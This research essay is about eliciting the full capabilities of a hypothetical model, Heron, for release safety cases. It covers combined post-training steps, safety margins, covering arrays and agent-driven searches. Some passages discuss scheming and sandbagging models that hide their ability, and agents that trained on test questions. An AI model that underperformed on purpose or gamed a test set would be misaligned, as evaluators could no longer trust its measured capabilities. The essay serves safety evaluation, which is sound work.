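Testers who miss a combination have not done enough elicitation, so the problem belongs under claim C8.1, even though C8.x looks like the weak point because it has no support. The procedure under C8.1 is to revise prompts, training and scaffolds until the gains diminish, and ideally until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. The template's assumption that untested combinations don't matter lies in this stopping rule. A team that saw only small gains from separate steps could stop and miss a much larger joint gain, as in the chemistry example.

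The template recommends tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, so a good team following it would probably combine some of these methods. None of the template's claims requires the team to record which combinations it tried. Goemans and colleagues warn elsewhere about interactions, but they mean that scores on separate tasks may not add up to a realistic picture of the whole attack.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used language models to estimate how likely the objections to a cyber-misuse case were to hold. The models rated every objection as highly likely except the one about a sudden ability to resist fine-tuning. Their estimates were consistent from run to run, but that doesn't make them accurate. According to the paper, more work on the case should also deal with most of the objections. Still, the estimates suggest the template is far from a finished argument.

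Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider models that might secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Developers could argue that such a model is safe by showing that it can't scheme, or that it couldn't cause a catastrophe if it did. Both arguments require "sufficient elicitation", which means testers must either bring out performance close to the model's maximum capability or know how to extrapolate to that maximum from their results.

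The testers rely on the assumption about combinations when they say that their best score is close to the ceiling. Their argument depends on the highest score that any possible combination could reach, which they cannot observe. They can easily find the highest score among the steps they tried, but it may be too low. Extrapolating from past improvements avoids having to try every combination, but it assumes that the next one will help about as much as earlier ones did.

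Balesni and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning against sandbagging can teach a method that doesn't suit the model. They imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. Training it on exact mathematical solutions could hide its real ability.

They also suggest checking whether scores rise smoothly with model size, since an unexpected drop might be a sign of sandbagging. For this comparison, the models must differ only in size and compute. If the company reorders Heron's post-training or adds a distillation step between models, the trend no longer isolates the effect of size and compute.

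For scheming, the developer may control which post-training stages the model goes through, which leaves fewer combinations to cover than with misuse by outsiders. That advantage disappears if others can retrain the model. Balesni and colleagues note that a person might fine-tune a model to carry out a harmful plan that the model couldn't have devised itself.

### Safety margins and lower thresholds

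A developer can allow for having missed the ceiling by adding a safety margin to the measured score before comparing it with the danger level. Goemans and colleagues would instead lower the danger level by using conservative thresholds. For a single test, the two methods are equivalent. Adding 25 points to Heron's score and requiring the total to stay below 50% is the same as requiring the original score to stay below 25%.

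Shah and colleagues describe a safety buffer between tests, measured in computing power or months, that gives the developer time to prepare safeguards before a growing model reaches the danger level. A six-month buffer doesn't help if the model was already above that level when the developer tested it.

Here is an invented example. Heron scores 20% on a set of hacking tasks, and the danger level is 50%. Testers try three further steps on separate copies. Training adds 6 points, a scaffold adds 8 and a larger token budget adds 5, for a total of 19. The company chooses a margin of 25 points, a little more than that total, and clears Heron at 45%. Whether this was safe depends on how the steps combine:

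| How the three steps combine | Highest score | Was clearing Heron safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best step helps | 28% | Yes |
| The gains add up | 39% | Yes |
| The gains add up, and each pair adds 5 points more | 54% | No |
| The gains add up, and one pair adds 47 points more, as in the chemistry example | 86% | No |

The margin is large enough if the interactions add less than 11 points in total, but the separate tests cannot show whether they do. Covering the last row would take a margin of 66 points, and no model could pass with that margin, even with a score of zero. The new scaffold happened to add the same amount to GPT-4 Turbo's score on its first attempt.

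A margin based on how much other people later improved on a developer's first scores for earlier models would be easier to defend, because those gains already include whatever combinations people tried. METR has outlined research to help set a margin for such improvements. The EU code also asks for a margin, and according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must account for gaps in their evaluations when setting it. But past gains may understate how much newer models would improve, as AISI's token-budget study suggested.

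Tse and colleagues want larger margins for open weights, because the developer can't restrict access or monitor use after release. They would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower measured score than a closed one. This makes sense, but a developer can't work out from it how much lower. A model that scores well below the danger level has room for a generous margin, but one close to it could pass only with a small margin, which would require much better evidence about how the post-training stages interact.

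## How to test combinations of steps

Testers can't run every combination of steps, so they should decide how to choose among them before they see any scores. A team that chooses as it goes can stop whenever the results look reassuring.

### What to fix in advance

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start from the decision that the results will inform and use it to choose an attacker, a capability and a threshold. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the power plant or waterworks that employs them. The capability is moving from one machine to another inside a network. The threshold is writing code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold during design, because a dispute does far more harm after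 the results arrive.

Their guidance doesn't cover which training steps testers should apply to the model first. A joint protocol would have to add this, and much of what it would add is still only proposed. The example entries below assume the company plans to publish Heron's weights.

| What to fix | Example for Heron | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five skilled people who have the weights | OpenAI's framework and the EU code tie testing to an attacker |
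| Steps and their strengths | Ten steps, such as training on 500 or 50,000 chemistry papers | Tse and colleagues list kinds of change; fixed strengths are a proposal |
| Starting checkpoints | The released model, and the base model if the company publishes it | System cards name several checkpoints; using them as starting points is a proposal |
| Allowed orders | Training steps in any order, then prompts and tools | A proposal, borrowed from software testing |
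| Budget | $20,000 and two weeks for each pipeline | AISI's study fixes token budgets; a budget per pipeline is a proposal |
| Held-out tasks | 200 tasks that no one uses while choosing or tuning pipelines | METR's separate test set; Gekker and colleagues' rule that tasks stay out of training |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the danger level or when the budget runs out | METR has a rule for a single set-up; a rule for many pipelines is a proposal |

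The actor determines most of the other entries. For example, if the company worried only about customers of its fine-tuning service, it would have one starting checkpoint and a short list of steps to test.

The test covers only the steps on the list. Each entry needs to specify the data, the reward and the length of the run, because the OLMo comparison showed that "RL" alone is too vague.

### Ten steps in six runs

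Ten steps that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, before counting different orders. Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often use a table called a covering array. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a covering array of strength t as a table of zeros and ones in which, for any t columns, every possible pattern appears in at least one row. If each column is a step and each row is a combination to test, strength 2 means that every pair of steps appears with both on, with both off, and with each one on alone.

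Say Heron's ten steps are training on chemistry papers (A), training against refusals (B), merging with another model (C), RL (D), training on a stronger model's answers (E), a better scaffold (F), quantisation (G), web search (H), a larger token budget (I) and repeated attempts (J). Six runs are enough to cover every pair:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
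| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

You can check this without going through all 45 pairs. Every step is off in run 1. Each step is on in exactly three of the other five runs, and no two steps are on in the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five share at least one run, so every pair is on together in some run. Because the two sets differ, each step in a pair is also on in some run where the other is off. For example, steps A and J are both on in run 4, A is on without J in runs 2 and 3, and J is on without A in runs 5 and 6.

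Several mathematicians proved independently, around 1970, how far this construction goes. The smallest number of runs that covers every pair among k steps is the smallest n for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Six runs can cover C(5, 3) = 10 steps, while five can cover only 4. A hundred steps would need ten runs. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) documents free software that builds and checks such tables.

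*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, applies the same kind of count to tests that weren't designed as a covering array. SoS-VO's *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that a set of 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft covered about 94% of the pair settings, while open-source tests of TLS, which encrypts web traffic, covered less than half.

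Heron's original pipeline had five steps, which form ten pairs. Each pair has four on/off settings, for a total of 40. The six stage tests cover 30 of these. In the other ten, the model goes through a later step without an earlier one, such as RL without preference training. A different set of six pipelines would cover all 40, as any five columns of the table above show.

Those six would cost more, though, because the stage tests all come from one training run, and cost is the most obvious objection to joint evaluation. In the ten-step table, the five runs that include any steps use a total of 30. Only 12 of those steps are training runs (A, B, D and E, three times each). The other 18 are merging, quantisation and changes in how people use the model. If the testers apply the steps in alphabetical order and save checkpoints, runs 2 and 3 can share their first three steps and run 4 can share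 the first of these, which cuts the training runs to nine.

At $20,000 each, five pipelines would cost at most $100,000. That's a lot for an academic group but not for a company that could afford Heron's original RL run. The objection about cost is harder to answer when the assumed attacker is rich. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss, and running five pipelines on that scale would multiply the cost by five.

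### Covering the orders

The table lists which steps to use but not their order. In *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) point out that one full ordering and its reverse are enough to test pairs, since any step that comes before another in the first ordering comes after it in the second. They call a set of orderings that covers every order of any t events a sequence covering array. *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) traces the idea to work by Spencer in the 1970s, though Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues believed it was new.

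The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the groups:

| Groups covered, out of ten steps | Runs for every on/off setting | Runs for every order |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 2 |
| Threes | 12 | 14 |
| Fours | 24 | 72 |
| All ten | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

The figures of 14 and 72 come from a simple search program, so smaller sets may exist.

Testers can combine the two designs by running each row of the six-run table twice, once with its steps in forward order and once in reverse. Run 1 has no steps to reverse, so this makes 11 pipelines out of the nearly ten million that ten steps allow. These 11 cover every on/off setting of every pair of steps, and both orders of each pair when both steps are on. For Heron, only the six steps that change the weights (A, B, C, D, E and G) need reversing. A scaffold or search tool is added after those steps, unless the RL run also uses it.

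Some orders of steps make no sense. Kuhn and colleagues faced this problem when they tested a confidential system in which operators boot a laptop, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices. These eight steps have 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and worth distinguishing. They began with 12 orderings of the seven steps after boot-up, which together covered every order of any three. Six of the 12 put the scan before opening the application, so they swapped steps or wrote valid variants. The tests found several errors that no order of two steps could explain, and that a single ordering and its reverse would have missed.

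Sequence covering arrays guarantee that one step comes somewhere before another, but not immediately before it. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* defends this with a review of failure reports, where failures were generally triggered by one event happening at some point before another. Post-training may be different, because adjacency mattered in Yu and colleagues' experiments, where refusals were usually hardest to unlearn straight after the model had learned them. In Heron's 11 pipelines, training on papers and training on a stronger model's answers are never adjacent. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses separate measures for adjacent and non-adjacent combinations, which would at least reveal that gap.

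### What the six runs can miss

A table of pairs can miss an interaction that needs three steps. Ten steps form 120 groups of three, and for 30 of those groups, none of the six runs has all three steps on. One of the 30 is the plausible combination of training on chemistry papers, a better scaffold and web search. Each group has eight possible on/off settings, which makes 960 in total, and the six runs cover 660 of them, or 69%. Covering all 960 takes 12 runs.

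Software testers have data on how large the groups need to be. NIST reports that software failures involve only a few factors, and that in several studies, covering every group of four to six found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. It adds that this is not guaranteed. In *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019) wrote that they knew of no software failure that had involved more than six variables. For ten on/off steps, covering every group of six would take somewhere between 96 and 116 runs, according to Lawrence and colleagues.

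This evidence is about software, where a given bug either appears or doesn't. It gives little idea of how many training steps have to combine before a language model can do something dangerous. A training step also isn't simply on or off, because the amount of training matters. Testers may see no effect from training Heron on 500 papers when 50,000 would have made a large difference. They can add different amounts of training to the table, but the table soon grows. Dwyer and Stevens's software needs 12 runs to cover the pairs among seven steps that can each be off, short or long.

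One destructive step can also hide what two others do together. Run 2 is the only run with both training on papers (A) and the scaffold (F) on, and it also has B, C, D and E on. If merging (C) damages Heron's chemistry, run 2 scores badly and the testers never see the 60% from the earlier chemistry example. The 12-run table solves this for any one destructive step, because it must include a run with A and F on and C off. If two steps can each hide the effect, the testers need the 24-run table.

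Evaluators could instead leave out steps that damage the model, since an attacker would avoid them anyway. It isn't always obvious which steps those are, though. Quantisation seems like one, but it can undo unlearning.

A high score also doesn't show which steps caused it. Run 4 has six steps on, so if it scores 60%, any of the 15 pairs they form could be responsible. To measure the interaction of every pair directly, as AISI's crossed design did for token budgets and feedback, the testers would need 56 runs: the starting model, each of the ten steps alone, and all 45 pairs.

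### Letting each result decide the next run

Following up the surprising result usually takes fewer runs. If run 4 scores 60% and the other runs score about 10%, the testers can repeat run 4 six times, leaving out a different step each time, to see which steps the high score depends on. This is a simple adaptive search, in which the testers use each result to choose the next run. They concentrate on the combinations that score high, much as an attacker would.

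However, an adaptive search needs scores that differ between pipelines. If every pipeline scores zero on a long attack, the search has no basis for choosing what to try next. Gekker and colleagues recommend tests with several checkpoints on the way to success, so that a model that does most of the task scores better than one that does none of it.

A model can do the searching. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a strong "builder" model write the scaffold for a weaker "target" model, whose weights stayed fixed. The builder tried its scaffold on 195 questions with known answers, studied the mistakes and revised the code. Qian and colleagues then tested the finished scaffold on a hidden set of 3,900 questions about what characters in a story or video believe and want.

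Without a scaffold, the target (GPT-5.4-mini) scored 0.488 on average, where 1 is perfect. These are its scores with scaffolds by Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers set to four levels of reasoning effort:

| Builder's effort | Target's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.711 | 0.222 |
| Medium | 0.793 | 0.305 |
| High | 0.807 | 0.319 |
| Extra-high | 0.856 | 0.368 |

An evaluator who used the low effort setting would have found about 60% of the gain that the same builder found at the highest setting. The protocol's budget should therefore include the effort setting as well as the number of attempts, because the number of times a builder tested its scaffold was almost unrelated to the final score.

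The best automatically designed scaffold, by GPT-5.5, scored 0.912, while a scaffold designed by people scored 0.939. Final scores from separate searches with identical settings sometimes differed by 0.2. The best scaffolds each fixed 83% of the target's original errors on average, but they fixed different ones, and together they fixed 97%. A company that runs only one automated search could easily underestimate Heron.

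### Overfitting and teaching

A search that tries many pipelines may pick one that raises the test score more than it improves the skill being tested. This looks like a minor problem in Qian and colleagues' experiment, where the builders' best scores on the 195 practice questions were, on average, only 0.021 higher than their scores on the full test.

But the hidden questions came from the same four collections as the practice questions. In one collection, the wording often gave the answer away, and the scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly. A rule that relies on such wording passes a hidden test of the same kind but may be useless on anything else. The company should therefore hold out some tasks written by different people in a different format. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a new task is different enough from a known one if solving it is easier than spotting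 the connection between them, though they admit that this is hard to establish in practice.

The search may also supply the capability instead of finding it. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions without any reasoning by the target. In another run, code answered practically all of them and the score was still 0.879, which really measures the program's performance. Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover ability that the target already has, which is hard to reconcile with a high score that hardly depends on the target.

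As with fine-tuning, the source of the capability matters little for a release decision. The testers only need to check that the actor could obtain the data and tools used in every step on the list.

The company can also measure how much Heron contributes by repeating the best pipeline with a weaker public model in Heron's place. If that model does just as well, withholding Heron would prevent very little. If it scores 20% and Heron scores 60%, the chemistry papers alone don't explain Heron's score. Gekker and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for this increase over what is already available, and they note that measuring it takes different tests from measuring the total risk.

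### When AI agents do the training

Agents can also search over training steps, which is closer to what joint evaluation needs. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,338 attempts by AI agents to post-train a small model. Each agent had ten hours and one powerful chip. The attempts came from PostTrainBench, a benchmark published earlier in 2026, and covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine.

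The agents prepared data, fixed crashes and improved on the base model in every subject, but they rarely changed their approach. Lim and colleagues looked at 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs and found that the agent had changed its strategy, meaning the training method, the source of the data or the sequence of stages, in 74 of them (2.1%). In the rest, it had only adjusted things like the learning rate or the format of the data.

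Only one of the 74 changes was to the sequence of stages, so an agent like this is a poor tool for finding interactions between stages unless someone tells it which stages to try.

The agent's first choice also depended little on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all the weights, while Codex CLI usually began with a method that uses less compute because it trains only a few. In further experiments, a second agent reviewed the results and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about settings and none of the 21 about strategy. On a set of programming problems, it wrote scripts for an RL run but never launched one.

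Lim and colleagues then went back to a point partway through three finished runs and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. They compared the result with what the agent had done by itself, and with a version in which they only asked it to reconsider:

| Test | Agent's own continuation | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
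| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The agent could carry out the other strategy, but it stayed with supervised fine-tuning every time Lim and colleagues asked it to reconsider.

The experiment was small, with one run per test and a base model of 1.7 billion weights. The researchers also chose the alternative and when to switch to it after seeing how the original run had gone, which an evaluator can't do. They used Claude Opus 4.6 because, in early trials, newer models such as Opus 5 either gave very uneven results or did things like training on the test questions. Newer agents may therefore change strategy more readily, but an evaluator who uses one has to keep the held-out tasks where it can't reach them.

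When the agent continued on its own on GSM8K, it ran five more rounds of SFT and ended at 47.8%, although it could have reached 65.2% in the time it had left. A tester who quits when scores stop improving may only have reached the limit of one strategy. A better stopping rule would require testers to try several strategies first and record which ones they tried.

The covering array could supply those strategies. The company could give each of the array's 11 pipelines to a separate agent, which must use the listed steps in the listed order but may tune everything else, which is the part agents do well. On the evidence here, this is only a suggestion, and someone would have to test whether it finds more than the same agents do without assigned pipelines.

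Other projects could provide better tools for the search. LLMZero (2026), cited by Lim and colleagues, uses agents to discover strategies for RL. Meta-Harness (2026), cited by Qian and colleagues, searches over scaffolds. Both are meant to make models more useful, but a company could run similar tools against a test of dangerous skills.

If such a search succeeds, the company will have built the model it feared someone else would build. It could lose control of that model, and anyone who stole it would not need to find the pipeline themselves. The company can reduce the risk by working on an isolated network, deleting the weights afterwards, and stopping as soon as a pipeline reaches the danger level, since it doesn't need to know how much more capable Heron could become. It can also screen pipelines on harmless chemistry and run only the most promising ones on dangerous tasks, although steps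 that interact strongly on harmless chemistry may not do so on dangerous tasks.

Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends partly on whether the company will publish Heron's weights. If it is about to publish them, other people could soon build the same model, so it's better to find out first what that model can do. If the weights will stay private, the test may create a model that would otherwise never have existed, so the company has good reason to limit itself to steps its customers could take and to treat theft of the weights as a separate question with stricter security.

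### What 60 failures can show

Neither a covering array nor an adaptive search gives a probability that some untested pipeline is dangerous, because the testers chose the runs deliberately. A random sample can give one. Suppose the company draws 60 pipelines independently from its list and none reaches the danger level. If p is the true share of dangerous pipelines, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

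p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The company can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of such pipelines are dangerous. To lower that bound to 1%, it would need to test 299 pipelines without a success, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The 60 results have to come from 60 separate pipelines. Testing six trained models with ten prompts each also gives 60 scores, but if RL went badly in one model, that affects all ten of its scores. The calculation also assumes that the tests detect every dangerous pipeline. If they detect only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 6%.

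More importantly, the bound applies only to pipelines drawn the way the company drew its sample. Suppose it flipped a coin for each of the ten steps and ran the ones that came up heads in random order. A behaviour that needs three particular steps would appear in one pipeline in eight, and 60 draws would almost certainly include it. If those three steps must also come in one particular order, with three destructive steps left out, only one pipeline in 384 qualifies, and the company would have an 86% chance of missing it. Heron would then be dangerous even though the company's statement that fewer than 5% of pipelines are dangerous was true.

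Even people who chose at random would probably find that pipeline eventually. If a thousand of them each tried one, there would be a 93% chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could publish the result. Someone who understands chemistry and training would skip the destructive steps and try the promising orders first, so the share of dangerous pipelines in the company's sample is almost useless for estimating their chances. For that kind of attacker, the company needs a bounding adversary that searches at least as well, and it can't attach a confidence level to a failed search.
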